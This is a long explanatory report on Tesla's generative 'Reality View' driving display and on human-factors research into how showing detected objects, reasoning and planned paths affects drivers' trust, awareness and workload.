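The driving network can receive new features every 56 milliseconds without waiting for the video, so the car may begin to brake for the child before the child appears on the screen. A lag of a few tenths of a second hardly matters to a driver checking whether the car has detected a parked truck. But it makes the screen too slow to be useful for anything sudden, even without counting the time the driver takes to look at it.

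### Does the picture show what the car perceives?

The best argument that the video matches what the car perceives is that the video network and the driving network share an encoder. If glare or a parked van removes all trace of a cyclist from the encoder's features, neither network can detect the cyclist. If the video shows a cyclist in the right place, turning when the real one turns, the features must contain that information, because the video network could hardly produce that match by chance. The driving network may still give that information no weight, as with the pothole.

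An early owner's night drive provides stronger evidence. 新智元 reports that Reality View showed a large branch that wind had brought down across the lane, and that the car backed up to make room to turn, then went around the branch over the grass on the left. Branches rarely lie across a lane, so the video network is unlikely to have generated one by mistake, and the maneuver indicates that the driving network also detected it. This is only one drive on which the display matched the car's driving, though, and owners may be less likely to share videos of drives on which it didn't.

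The same article quotes an owner who was amazed that FSD could recognize ocean waves. The inference from the display to what the car perceives is much weaker here, because any generator with enough training footage would draw waves on a stretch of sea. The video network needs information that there is water beside the road, but it can draw waves even if the driving network doesn't distinguish a wave from a wall.

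This difference between surprising and predictable content matters most when something is missing from the screen. A cyclist on the screen is strong evidence that the features contain one, but an empty lane is weaker evidence that they contain nothing, because an empty lane is the most ordinary thing to draw when the evidence is poor. A supervising driver is looking for missed objects, and when the car misses a cyclist, the screen may show a convincing empty road.

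Research on related models supports the concern. *From Feed-Forward to Flow* (Chen, 2026) compares two ways of producing views of a scene from limited images. Networks that reconstruct the scene directly tend to blur whatever is ambiguous, whereas generative networks invent "plausible but scene-inconsistent detail". The details matched the scene better when the network had more information, such as closer observations. Chen did not study Tesla's model and so gives no error rate for Reality View. But Tesla's network does a similar task, because it has to draw the street from a position where there is no camera.

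From that viewpoint above the car, a camera could see over a parked van to the sidewalk behind it. The car's real cameras can't, so the network must fill in that area. If a pedestrian walked behind the van a moment ago, the features may preserve the person's likely path. But the cameras have no record of a child who has been standing there all along, and the video network still has to generate something for that part of the frame. It may show the driver a complete sidewalk with nobody on it, whereas the older display could leave the space blank to reflect the missing information.

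Errors can also arise because each block starts from the last one. An object may linger after the features have stopped supporting it. A cyclist who persisted for two extra blocks would stay on the screen 0.44 seconds too long. The network could also be slow to add a new object because the previous frames show an empty road, which would be more dangerous. How often either error happens depends on how Tesla trained the network to weigh new features against old frames.

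The video may also leave out things the driving network uses. A stopped car several hundred feet ahead matters a great deal at 70 mph, but it takes up very little of a picture seen from above and behind the Tesla. The driving network may respond to traces of that car in the features even if the video network has no room to draw it. The video probably won't show uncertainty either. openpilot's display can fade a lane line as the model's confidence in it falls, but a realistic street scene has no natural way to show a cyclist who is 40% likely to be there, so the video network has to draw the cyclist, leave them out or produce something that looks like a glitch.

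The display already has visible glitches. Besides the drifting letters on road signs that TMTPost describes, *Tesla's FSD Update Looks Like Something Out Of A Video Game* (Anderson, 2026) reports that curbs and lane markings sometimes morph and shift. Unreadable letters on a shop sign are harmless, but a bending curb is harder to dismiss because the car needs to know where the curb is. The features may leave the curb's position uncertain, in which case the driver should pay closer attention, or they may be accurate and the small video network may be drawing them badly.

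Engineers with access to both networks could measure how faithfully the video shows what affects the driving. They could digitally remove a cyclist from recorded camera footage, run the original and edited versions through the system, and check whether the driving commands and the video change together. If the system slowed the car for the cyclist but the video showed an empty lane, the video would have left out something that affected the driving. If the video showed the cyclist but the driving commands were the same for both versions, the video would have included something the driving network ignored, at least in that situation. Repeating this for many objects, distances and lighting conditions would tell drivers far more about what they can infer from the screen than a statement that both networks share an encoder.

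### First reactions

Reality View made a strong first impression on people who know computer graphics. Tim Sweeney, the founder of Epic Games, whose Unreal Engine draws the scenes in many video games and some cars, said that world models had left traditional game engines far behind, according to 新智元. He was praising the quality of the picture, which doesn't show whether a cyclist on the screen is also affecting the car's braking.

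Some reviewers saw a practical benefit. deCourville wrote that the view can help people understand how the car perceives its surroundings, and can help them find a parking space when they are driving themselves. Nedelea argued that it gives a much better idea of what is around the car and what the car is about to do. Nedelea's evidence was a drive of about 25 minutes by Sawyer Merritt, who posts videos about Tesla. Merritt could see which parking space the car had picked before it turned in. That is an advantage over a display without a parking preview, and it depends on the pin rather than on how realistic the other parked cars look.

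Merritt also had trouble changing the parking space the car had chosen. Tesla says that Reality View lets drivers "see and control what FSD is planning to do", and 新智元 describes an owner tapping another pin and the car immediately changing course. When Merritt tapped another space, nothing happened. The car parked there only after Merritt took over, selected the space and switched FSD back on. Anderson found the new view less responsive to taps and swipes than the old one. Even if the screen shows the street accurately, a driver who wrongly believes a tap has changed the plan will be mistaken about what the car will do next.

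On the same drive, the car braked for someone running across a parking lot before Merritt noticed them. This fairly counts as a success for the driving software, but the display played no part in it and, with a lag of a few tenths of a second, could have given little warning.

In the sharpest criticism of Reality View, *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View' Instead Of Paying Attention*, DaSilva (2026) placed the feature in a tradition of Tesla party tricks and objected that it draws drivers' eyes from the real road. The objection would hold even if the picture were perfectly accurate, because a driver watching the screen is still not watching the road. A reviewer's first drive can't establish whether drivers look at Reality View for longer than they looked at the old icons. That would require measuring their eye movements.

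Owners' later reports will also be hard to interpret because version 15 changed the driving and the display in the same update. Tesla says that drivers now have to make critical interventions 25 times less often, but it does not give the earlier rate. If owners come to trust their cars more this winter, the cause may be better driving, a better display or both. Separating the two would require comparing drivers who use version 15 with Reality View to drivers who use the same software with only the map.

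## Which parts of the car's reasoning should a display reveal?

Driving software computes far more than a driver could take in from a screen, including paths it rejected and objects that don't affect the car, so designers have to choose what to show. One common guide is the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which sorts information about an automated system into three levels.

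### The three levels

Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed the model at the US Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). Their two examples were a robot that accompanies soldiers on foot and an operator who supervises several unmanned vehicles at once. Earlier studies had found that operators sometimes doubted such systems because they couldn't tell what the systems were doing or why.

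Level 1 information covers the system's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including constraints such as terrain or fuel. Level 3 covers its predictions of what will happen, its likelihood of success and the uncertainty in those predictions.

The SAT levels follow Endsley's division of situation awareness into perceiving, understanding and anticipating, but they describe what an interface shows a person about the system rather than what the person knows about a situation. An interface can also skip a SAT level, whereas Endsley's levels build on one another. Chen and colleagues argue that an operator in an urgent situation may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. The model also draws on an AI research framework that describes software agents by their beliefs, desires and intentions, and on Lee's advice to let operators see a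 system's purpose, process and performance.

### A pedestrian half hidden by a van

Suppose a car with partial automation is going 30 mph on a city street. A van is parked on the right, and a pedestrian's head and shoulders are visible beyond its hood. Another car is coming the other way. The software has detected all three and begins to slow the car. A center screen could show the following at each level.

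| SAT level | What the screen would draw |
|---|---|
| 1 | Icons for the van, the pedestrian and the oncoming car; a blue line straight ahead for the car's path; a target speed of 15 mph |
| 2 | A highlight around the pedestrian with the words "Slowing for pedestrian"; gray shading over the area behind the van that the cameras can't see; a mark on the oncoming car to show why the car won't move left |
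| 3 | A fan-shaped area where the pedestrian may walk in the next three seconds, which widens as the prediction becomes less certain; a bar across the lane where the car expects to stop if the pedestrian steps out |

The gray shading has a precedent in the Army work, where the robot was supposed to report to its operator when it lacked information about where it could shelter from enemy fire. On the street, the shading shows the driver that somebody else could be standing behind the van, even if the software hasn't detected anyone there.

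### How the levels differ from the software's stages

The three SAT levels don't match the software's stages of detection, prediction and maneuver planning, which Colley and colleagues used to compare displays.

| Item on the screen | Software stage | SAT level |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian icon | Detection | 1 |
| Confidence that the object is a pedestrian | Detection | 3, if anywhere |
| Pedestrian's likely path | Prediction | 3 |
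| "Slowing for pedestrian" | Prediction and planning | 2 |
| Car's path and target speed | Planning | 1 |
| Where the car expects to stop | Planning | 3 |

The car's path belongs to SAT level 1 because it is a proposed action, even though it is among the last things the software computes. Researchers who start from Endsley's levels often classify it differently. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) treats the path as support for Endsley's level 3 because it helps drivers anticipate what the car will do. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou, 2022) puts a pedestrian's intention to cross at Endsley's level 2, although a SAT display would normally count it as a projection. Two experiments on "level 3" displays may therefore have shown people different kinds of information.

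Level 2 information is also the hardest to get from the software. An end-to-end driving network keeps no record of which object made it slow down, so the words "Slowing for pedestrian" would have to come from somewhere else. In *A Transparency Paradox*, for example, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) built an explainer for a simulated car. A decision-tree model predicted the car's action, and the explanation listed the factors behind that prediction. When the tree predicted the wrong action, fixed rules supplied an explanation instead. Such explanations can sound right without giving the actual cause of the car's behavior.

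### What happens when a display shows more

Avetisyan and colleagues most directly tested the effect of adding one level at a time. In their online study, 340 licensed US drivers watched six short simulator videos and judged a car that did not need constant supervision. Some participants saw no explanation. The others saw text at one of three levels, with or without a synthetic voice. In one video, the car stops abruptly, and seconds later a pedestrian crosses behind a bus. The level 1 text was "Running pedestrian detected". Level 2 added that the pedestrian intended to cross, and level 3 added "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian".

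The researchers paused each video to ask what was near the car, why it mattered and what might happen next. People given any explanation answered more questions correctly than people given none, but scores did not differ significantly among the three levels of explanation. Some of the improvement may have come from reading, since a caption that mentions a pedestrian contains the answer to a question about who is in front of the car. Trust was significantly higher at level 2 than at either of the other levels or with no explanation. The effect was small, with the level accounting for about 3% of the variation in trust scores.

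In *Investigating what level of visual information inspires trust in a user* (Ma, Morris and colleagues, 2021), showing the car's next action appeared to increase trust more than showing only traffic signs and detected objects. Thirty people sat in a stationary vehicle, watched ten videos of real drives and imagined that a highly automated car was driving them. Ten had no display, ten saw traffic signs and detected objects on a tablet behind the steering wheel, and ten also saw what the car would do next. On a scale from 20 to 140, average trust was 91 with no display, 92 with signs and detected objects, and 105 when the display added the car's next action.

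Ma and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for that difference, but the statistical support is weaker than this implies. Treating each group's total scores for the ten videos as ten independent observations gives exactly their test statistics, which suggests that they did the same. But the same ten people produced all ten of a group's totals, so a few unusually trusting participants could have raised every one.

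The value of extra information also depends on what the car is doing. In *Information vs situation* (2025), an online experiment with still images, 206 people imagined themselves in the driver's seat and chose how much of the driving to leave to the car. They saw either a simple navigation display or a full list of the data the car was processing, with a recommended action. In one story, the car slowed to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street before a school hidden by trees came into view. The fuller display raised trust during the unexplained slowdown, but made no significant difference before it or once the school was visible. The effect was small. A randomly chosen person with the fuller display would report more trust than one with the simple display about 61% of the time, counting ties as half.

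The paper also describes a simulator experiment in which Koo and colleagues gave drivers spoken messages about automatic braking. Drivers drove poorly when they heard only "The car is braking", which is level 1 information. They drove better when they heard only the reason, "Obstacle ahead", which is level 2, and they preferred that message. Hearing both led to the safest driving but also to more negative feelings. The experiment gives designers a reason not to omit level 2 to save space, because a driver who doesn't know why the car is braking may try to prevent the braking.

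*Principles of transparency for autonomous vehicles* (2019), by Pokam and colleagues, divides displays by function instead of level. The researchers tested five augmented-reality interfaces for highly automated driving with 45 people. Each interface included some or all of four functions: acquiring information, analyzing it, making decisions and carrying out actions. In the first results, information acquisition and action execution seemed necessary, but participants preferred the interface that showed the most. Preference is weak evidence, though, because people can like a display that doesn't improve their understanding.

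Petersen and colleagues let drivers look away from the road in their takeover experiment. They also tracked the drivers' eyes and measured how close the drivers came to the stopped vehicles. The shorter of the two spoken messages was "Stopped vehicle ahead". The longer one added either "No action needed" or "Take control now". The average results were as follows.

| | No message | Shorter message | Longer message |
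|---|---|---|---|
| Trust score | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 7.9 | 8.2 | 8.9 |
| Share of time looking at the road | 18% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Distance from the stopped vehicle when changing lanes | 97 m | 130 m | 85 m |

Both messages raised trust significantly, but only the longer one significantly raised situation awareness. With it, drivers felt better informed but looked at the road about a third less. The longer message began 1.5 seconds earlier than the shorter one, yet drivers changed lanes 45 meters closer to the stopped vehicle, apparently because they had learned to wait for the instruction. With the longer message, drivers who trusted the automation more also found more letters in the letter-search task, but trust made little difference with the shorter message or no message.

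### Does transparency improve trust calibration?

In the SAT model, Chen and colleagues predict that transparency will help people calibrate their trust, so that they accept what the system does when it is right and override it when it is wrong. They write that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency", because learning more about an unreliable system should make people trust it less. Higher trust would therefore not, by itself, support the model.

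Testing this requires a car that sometimes fails. Suppose drivers face ten scenes that the car will handle and ten that it won't. Without a display, they take over in four of each. If a display reduces this to two of each, it has raised trust, but drivers now miss eight failures instead of six. If they instead take over in one of the scenes the car can handle and eight of those it can't, the display has improved calibration.

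Most of the experiments above don't allow this comparison. Ma and colleagues deliberately left out accidents and near misses, and the messages in Petersen and colleagues' experiment were always correct. Their results show how people respond to more information about a system that works as described.

Wang and colleagues studied silent failures, in which a car misses a hazard or plans a path into it without warning the driver. In a simulator, 48 drivers supervised a partially automated car through six such failures, including one in which a pedestrian emerged from behind a parked vehicle. The simulated windshield showed boxes around detected objects, a green line for the planned path, both, or neither. During a failure, the hazard had no box, the green line ran into the hazard, or both.

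Showing detected objects improved situation awareness the most, and the study's analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers mainly by improving awareness. Showing the planned path built more trust, but that is hard to count as a benefit because the car failed in all of these events. The object display looks more useful for a supervising driver, although an average of only 12 people used each display.

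In an experiment by Omeiza and colleagues, 39 people rode as passengers in a virtual-reality simulator and heard either vague explanations that hid perception errors or specific ones that revealed them. Passengers felt less safe and more anxious when the specific explanations revealed many errors than when they revealed few. This fits the prediction that transparency lowers trust in a system that performs badly. A robotaxi company might avoid such transparency for this reason, especially when the error is as harmless as calling a van a bus. A supervising driver could respond to the errors by watching the road more closely, but the passengers could do nothing about them.

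Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) report in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that operators consistently performed better as agents became more transparent, and that they considered transparent agents more trustworthy. The performance gains are better evidence for the model than the trust ratings, which support it only if the agents deserved that trust. But these findings may not apply to drivers. Someone who supervises remote vehicles may depend on the interface for nearly everything, while a driver can see the street and has less time to study a screen.

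### Clutter, workload and reading time

A driver may have about five seconds before reaching the half-hidden pedestrian. In the parked-vehicle event that Wang and colleagues designed, the vehicle is visible from about 70 meters away, which a car going 30 mph covers in 5.2 seconds. The table illustrates how much a driver could read in that time, using the text that Avetisyan and colleagues used for the pedestrian behind the bus and an assumed reading speed of four words a second.

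| Text shown | Words | Reading time | Distance traveled at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 3 | 0.75 seconds | 33 feet |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 11 | 2.75 seconds | 121 feet |
| Levels 1 to 3 | 17 | 4.25 seconds | 187 feet |

With all three levels, the driver would have about one second left to look up, decide and brake. Symbols are faster to read than sentences, but the driver still has to find the right one and work out what it means.

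Chen and colleagues acknowledge that more information should mean more work for the operator, but they argue that a display can reduce that work by doing calculations and combining several facts in one graphic. The bar that marks the car's expected stopping point does both, so the driver doesn't have to estimate the braking distance from the car's speed. They also recommend graphics or ranges over numerical probabilities, which people often misinterpret. A widening fan would follow that advice better than "90% risk".

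In the online study by Avetisyan and colleagues, level 2 text created significantly more workload than level 1 text or none, but adding level 3 did not increase it further. Content may matter more than the number of levels. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) cites a comparison in which showing other road users' predicted paths increased cognitive load, while showing the car's own planned path increased trust. On a busy street there may be a dozen predicted paths but only one planned path. Designers could reduce clutter by showing predictions only for people who might enter the car's lane, but this could hide a wrong prediction about someone else.

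People also disagree about how much they want to see. In a design workshop that preceded *Information vs situation*, some participants wanted a minimal display that communicated only in an emergency, while others wanted to see at any moment how the car understood the scene. The SAT model lists kinds of information but does not specify when to show each one. Pokam Meguia, Chauvin and Debernard explicitly asked when to show information and what to prioritize in their design work for automated cars. For the pedestrian by the van, a display could reasonably show the icon and the hidden area as the car approaches, then add the reason when the car begins to slow.

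### When the displayed information is wrong

All three levels can be wrong together. Suppose the software misses the half-hidden pedestrian. Level 1 shows a parked van and a clear lane, level 2 gives no reason to slow down, and level 3 predicts that the car will pass safely. The display is faithful to the software's reasoning. Although the levels appear to confirm one another, they all depend on the same missed detection, so levels 2 and 3 add detail but no evidence that the lane is clear.

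The SAT model has no separate level for whether the system's information is true. Wang and colleagues make the related criticism that much earlier work on explanations in cars assumes the car has perceived its surroundings correctly.

Chen and colleagues do address reliability. They write that operators need accurate status information to check a plan, and their level 3 includes a system's limitations, likelihood of error and past performance. They also cite an experiment by Neyedli and colleagues in which people relied on automation more appropriately when the interface showed how reliable it was. A car could similarly warn that its software often misses pedestrians beside parked vehicles at dusk. Like the gray shading behind the van, this warning would still be useful if the software missed the pedestrian, because neither depends on detecting that person.

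## Does showing detected objects change trust, awareness or workload?

People who can see what a car has detected usually feel better informed, and when researchers test them, they often do know more about the scene. The effects on trust and workload are less consistent and depend on what else the display shows. Nearly all participants were passengers, and the car rarely made a mistake that mattered, so when trust rose, the experiments seldom showed whether it had become more accurate.

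### Trust after one drive and after three

In *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving*, Haeuslschmid, von Buelow and colleagues (2017) put 30 people in a parked Volkswagen and projected videos of city driving onto the garage wall in front of it. A small display seemed to float above the hood. On one drive, it showed a miniature 3D world based on Tesla's display. On another, a cartoon chauffeur looked toward the same objects. On a third, there were only turn signals. Participants pressed a button to start each drive and had no control after that.

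Right after each seven-minute drive, trust on a scale from 0 to 4 averaged 2.9 with the miniature world, 2.7 with the chauffeur and 2.4 with the turn signals. These differences were not statistically significant. The miniature world scored significantly higher than both other displays only at the end, when participants had seen all three and rated them side by side. The researchers attributed this to reflection and comparison, but participants may also have guessed by then which display was expected to do best.

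Eighteen people said they would want the miniature world in their own car, six chose the chauffeur, four chose the turn signals, and two wanted no display. Some felt safer when they could see that the car had assessed the situation correctly, while others felt safer without a display. The researchers had animated the miniature world by hand to match the videos, so participants never saw it make a detection error, such as missing a cyclist.

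Two other experiments link trust to showing what the car knows about its surroundings. Sonoda and Wada (2017) state their finding in their title, *Displaying System Situation Awareness Increases Driver Trust in Automated Driving*. In *AR4CAD*, a simulator study with 18 people, Müller, Colley and colleagues (2022) found that trust depended heavily on showing other road users and the car's driving decisions, and less on information about particular locations.

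In the largest experiment, Colley and colleagues found no significant effect of showing detected objects on trust, in line with their 2021 study of similar overlays. They made eight versions of their video of a drive through Ulm, covering every combination of showing or hiding detected objects, predictions about other road users, and the car's planned path. Each of the 216 participants watched one version online, imagining themselves as passengers.

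In an experiment reported in a 2022 paper, showing the planned path lowered trust from 3.54 to 3.11 on a five-point scale. The drop was 0.43 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* incorrectly cites this experiment as showing that the planned path raised trust.

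### How dislike of the picture lowered ratings of the car

The predictions got the worst reception in the Ulm experiment. A colored circle above each pedestrian showed whether the person seemed likely to cross, and arrows showed the paths of other vehicles. The table compares the versions with and without these predictions.

| Rating | Without predictions | With predictions | Difference in standard deviations |
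|---|---|---|---|
| Visual clutter (1–7) | 2.5 | 4.2 | 0.9 |
| Mental workload (1–20) | 9.9 | 12.4 | 0.5 |
| "Recognizes all pedestrians" (1–7) | 5.7 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| "Recognizes all vehicles" (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Quality of steering (1–7) | 6.0 | 5.6 | 0.3 |

Everyone watched the same drive, with identical steering, but people who saw the predictions rated the steering slightly lower and were more inclined to think they would have driven better than the car. Colley and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which an impression of one quality affects judgments of others. On this account, viewers compared each circle with their own guess about whether the pedestrian would cross, noticed that some circles were wrong, and thought less of the car in general. These comparisons could also explain the extra workload.

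A simpler explanation for some of the low ratings is that the display was incomplete. Viewers who saw the predictions also thought the car was worse at recognizing signposts, which the display did not mark. Because it did mark people and vehicles, they may have reasonably inferred that the car had failed to see the signposts.

The steering rating is better evidence of a halo effect, because nothing in the prediction display concerned steering. But the result is statistically weak, with a p-value of 0.03. The researchers tested up to seven effects on each of about 30 ratings, roughly 200 tests, so we should expect about ten to reach significance by chance. The results for clutter, workload and pedestrian recognition are much more secure, with p-values of 0.001 or less.

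### Did the participants overtrust the car?

Colley and colleagues conclude that people trusted the car too much when they saw only the plain video. Almost none of the displays led to higher ratings of the car than the plain video did, and some led to lower ones. People who knew nothing about what the car had detected therefore trusted it about as much as anyone else. They also reported only moderate interest in automated cars, so the researchers doubt that they knew enough to justify this trust. If the trust was unjustified, displays that showed flicker and uncertainty brought it closer to the right level.

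But the results don't fit this explanation well. The overlay of detected objects also showed misses and flicker, so it should have lowered ratings too, but the researchers report no drop in trust or in the rating for recognizing pedestrians. The planned path did lower trust, even though it was hand-drawn like the other arrows and showed only simulated uncertainty. Clutter could explain the poor ratings for the predictions, but not the drop in trust for the path, which had no significant effect on clutter.

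It's also unclear how much viewers should have trusted the car. The networks analyzed the footage after the drive and had no part in the driving. A viewer who trusted the car because it drove well and one who distrusted it because the overlay flickered would both have been right, because they were judging the driving and the networks separately, which in a real car would be parts of one system.

The researchers thought carmakers were unlikely to offer customers a display that reveals such weaknesses. They suggested putting the overlays online instead, to teach the public what the technology can and can't do.

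### What people notice

People who feel aware of a scene may still have missed a cyclist, so an experiment needs to test what they noticed. In *Catch My Drift*, Lindemann, Lee and Rigoll (2018) did so by stopping a simulated drive at prepared moments, blacking out the screens and asking questions. Thirty-two people rode through a city as passengers in a room-sized simulator with 3D projection, where the steering wheel and pedals did nothing. Each person took four drives of about three minutes, with and without the full display, in clear weather and in fog that cut visibility to about 50 meters.

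The full display outlined possible hazards in yellow and immediate threats in red on a simulated windshield. It also showed arrows for oncoming traffic, a bar marking the car's predicted stopping point in an emergency, and panels with traffic rules and the car's confidence. Without it, participants saw only basic information such as speed and navigation.

| | Clear, basic | Clear, full display | Fog, basic | Fog, full display |
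|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the questions | 50% | 70% | 39% | 65% |
| Self-rated awareness (1–19) | 10.7 | 13.8 | 8.3 | 13.4 |
| Trust (1–7) | 4.6 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Stress (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Scores rose by 0.74 standard deviations in clear weather and 1.13 in fog, which are large gains for an experiment of this kind. Part of the gain may have come from the scoring method. Participants earned points for marking real threats and lost none for marking harmless objects, so a display that made them mark more of everything would have raised their scores.

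Some questions were also about information that the display showed directly, such as the directions from which cars were entering an intersection. That information was always correct because the simulator had complete data on the traffic. In real fog, cameras could fail to detect the same cars that the passenger can't see, so a display that relied on those cameras would help less.

Lindemann and colleagues also compared how aware people felt with how well they scored. Without the full display, people who felt more aware tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.38. With it, the correlation was no longer significant, although scores varied about as much. The display improved awareness on average but left people less able to judge how much they had noticed. This hardly matters for a passenger, but a supervising driver who has missed a cyclist and feels fully informed has less reason to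 look again.

The experiment compared the whole interface with almost nothing, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from outlining objects. The Ulm experiment separated the parts but measured awareness only by self-report. Showing detected objects had no significant effect on overall awareness, but it improved people's ratings of how well they understood the situation, mainly when the planned path was also visible. Viewers who saw the path without the objects found the reasons for the car's behavior less clear, and those who saw both found them clearer. This is presumably because a bend in the path is harder to understand when the display doesn't show what the car is avoiding.

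### Workload and displays designed for good ratings

In the Ulm experiment, only the predictions significantly increased mental workload. Marking detected objects did not, possibly because a red patch on a pedestrian requires no extra effort from a viewer who has already seen the pedestrian.

Designers could also adjust a display until people report less effort. In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments*, an algorithm changed 16 settings, such as whether to highlight detected objects and how transparent to make the highlights, to lower mental effort and raise ratings of trust, safety, usefulness and appearance. Seventy-four people took part online over three days, as passengers in a simulated city. After the first day, the researchers randomly assigned each person with a display to keep the same design or have the algorithm continue adjusting it once a day. A separate group saw no display.

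Among people whose displays kept changing, mental effort fell from 7.3 to 4.4 on a 20-point scale, and trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5. After the first day, the gap between this group and the people with fixed designs grew significantly for mental effort, perceived safety, usefulness and appearance, but not for trust. The group with changing displays did trust the car significantly more on average over the three days, but this is a weaker test because it includes the first day, when the researchers had not yet treated the groups differently.

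On the first day, some participants started from a random design and let an algorithm improve it. Over the three days, they trusted the car more than people who used a design by experts. Some of the difference may be due to familiarity, because on the first day they watched a 33-second drive 15 times before rating the final design, while people with the experts' design took only one three-minute ride that day.

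The algorithm's objective is a bigger concern. If flickering highlights lower trust, an algorithm optimized for high trust ratings may fade them or switch them off. That may be acceptable for a robotaxi passenger, but it could hide from a supervising driver a sign that the software keeps losing track of a cyclist. The researchers acknowledge that all their measures were subjective and that optimized displays might change how people monitor the car.

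### Tests on real roads

*What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) tested displays in real vehicles, using mixed reality to add graphics to passengers' view. The graphics showed what the car perceived, what it was paying attention to, or both, and appeared either all the time or only in risky situations. Showing what the car perceived improved passengers' ratings of usability, trust, safety and their own awareness without adding mental load, even when the display gave no reasons for the car's actions. The study also found that an estimate of traffic risk could determine when to show an explanation, which would help passengers who felt overwhelmed.

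This is better evidence that passengers like to see detected objects than a video would provide, since they could feel the car brake and turn in real traffic. It also suggests that the Ulm experiment's finding of no effect on trust may not apply to real rides.

In *Context-Based Prototyping of Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, Flohr (2023) ran on-road tests that combined a live display of detected objects with the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a person secretly does the work of the automation. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments* cites both road studies as confirming that such displays are important for keeping trust at an appropriate level. However, the display shows what the detector finds, while the hidden driver relies on their own view of the road. If the detector misses a cyclist, the driver can still give the cyclist plenty of room, and a passenger who becomes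 nervous has misjudged that ride. The method is therefore better suited to studying comfort and comprehension than to studying whether trust is at an appropriate level.

### How to measure whether trust is accurate

Researchers could test calibration by assigning separate groups to ride with or without the display in each of two cars, one that detects nearly every cyclist and one that often misses them. If the display improves calibration, it should raise trust in the better car and lower it in the worse one. These changes could cancel out, so average trust across both cars might show no effect even if the display worked perfectly. Haeuslschmid and colleagues tested only the equivalent of the better car.

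Another approach is to stop the drive just before the car reacts and ask how likely it is to respond correctly. Lindemann and colleagues already asked participants what they expected the car to do next, so their method would mainly need some scenes in which the car gets it wrong. Researchers could then score each answer as

(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the car responds correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

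Suppose a car handles 90% of scenes with pedestrians but only 50% of scenes with cyclists, and the two are equally common. One person always estimates the car's chance of handling a scene at 70%. Another estimates 90% for pedestrians and 50% for cyclists. Both have an average trust of 70%, which matches the car's overall reliability, but the first person's average Brier score is 0.21 and the second's is 0.17, where lower is better. A questionnaire with a single item such as "I trust the system" would not reveal that the first person trusts the car too much around cyclists.

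*Influences on Drivers' Understandings of Systems by Presenting Image Recognition Results* (Yang, Inoue and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing calibration than the passenger studies did. Its 18 participants, aged 20 to 25, had to supervise a simulated partially automated car and take over in an emergency. One group saw boxes around the objects a real detector had found. The researchers set up the detector to recognize cars, buses and trucks but not motorcycles or traffic cones, so attentive drivers could learn what it missed.

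After two drives, people who had seen the boxes were significantly better at judging that the system couldn't recognize motorcycles (p = 0.0004). But the groups did not differ significantly on any of the six questions about trust and use, including whether the system was reliable and whether it was fine to look away from the traffic. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

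The boxes also didn't help drivers intervene sooner when a car pulled out from a side road or when the vehicle ahead changed lanes to reveal traffic cones. Reaction times did not differ significantly between the groups in either emergency, and some participants said they had been looking at the display when the emergency began. The driving system followed only the vehicle ahead and did not use the detector, so it would not necessarily brake for a car with a box around it.

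Wang and colleagues also had drivers supervise the automation, but they tested takeovers only when it failed without warning. Measuring calibration would also require closely matched scenes that the car handles correctly.

### What online videos leave out

Online viewers can't be hurt if they trust a car that makes a mistake, so a trust rating of 4 out of 5 may not predict whether the same person would sit calmly in a real car heading toward a cyclist. Haeuslschmid and colleagues made their garage setup as realistic as they could, and some participants said they forgot where they were, but the researchers still warned that trust might differ in a real car.

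Viewers also have nothing to supervise. Colley and colleagues told participants to follow the whole journey attentively, and a script stopped them from skipping ahead. They excluded 25 of the 241 people recruited for failing attention checks. This is normal in online research and ensures that the ratings come from people who watched. But a study of supervision should keep people whose attention wanders, because they are the drivers most at risk. The workload ratings are similarly limited because they cover the effort of watching a video but not the added work of checking the road and staying ready to brake.

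Finally, people watching a video can't intervene. If they notice that the display hasn't highlighted a cyclist, they can only rate the car lower afterward. A driver could slow down, watch more closely or take over, and might do so while still saying that they trust the car. Video studies therefore can't show whether a driver who notices the missing highlight would brake. They are still useful for comparing designs, because everyone sees the same traffic, and they can reveal that a display is cluttered or confusing before it is tested on a road.

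## Does it help to show the planned path or next maneuver?

A driver can't tell from a missing cyclist icon what the car will do. A path preview, which is a drawing or symbol of the car's planned path, is more direct evidence. If the path shown runs through the cyclist's position, the driver can see the mistake before the car makes it. Feierle, Beller and Bengler (2019) similarly reason in *Head-Up Displays in Urban Partially Automated Driving* that a driver supervising the system, who may have to step in immediately, needs to know what it is planning as well as what it is doing.

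### From a plan to a line

Planning software produces a series of positions for the next few seconds, each with a time and a speed. The table compares two three-second plans for a car going 20 m/s (about 45 mph), one that holds that speed and one that brakes at 4 m/s².

| Time from now | Holding speed | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20 m ahead, at 20 m/s | 18 m ahead, at 16 m/s |
| 2 seconds | 40 m ahead, at 20 m/s | 32 m ahead, at 12 m/s |
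| 3 seconds | 60 m ahead, at 20 m/s | 42 m ahead, at 8 m/s |

On a straight road, a plan to brake for a cyclist follows the same line as a plan to maintain speed. A band of fixed length therefore doesn't show the braking, which is what a driver approaching the cyclist most needs to know about. Designers have to show the speed another way, and openpilot does so by coloring its path by planned acceleration. Wang and colleagues drew a green line covering the next three to five seconds and shaded an area to show the car's current safety margin for braking and steering.

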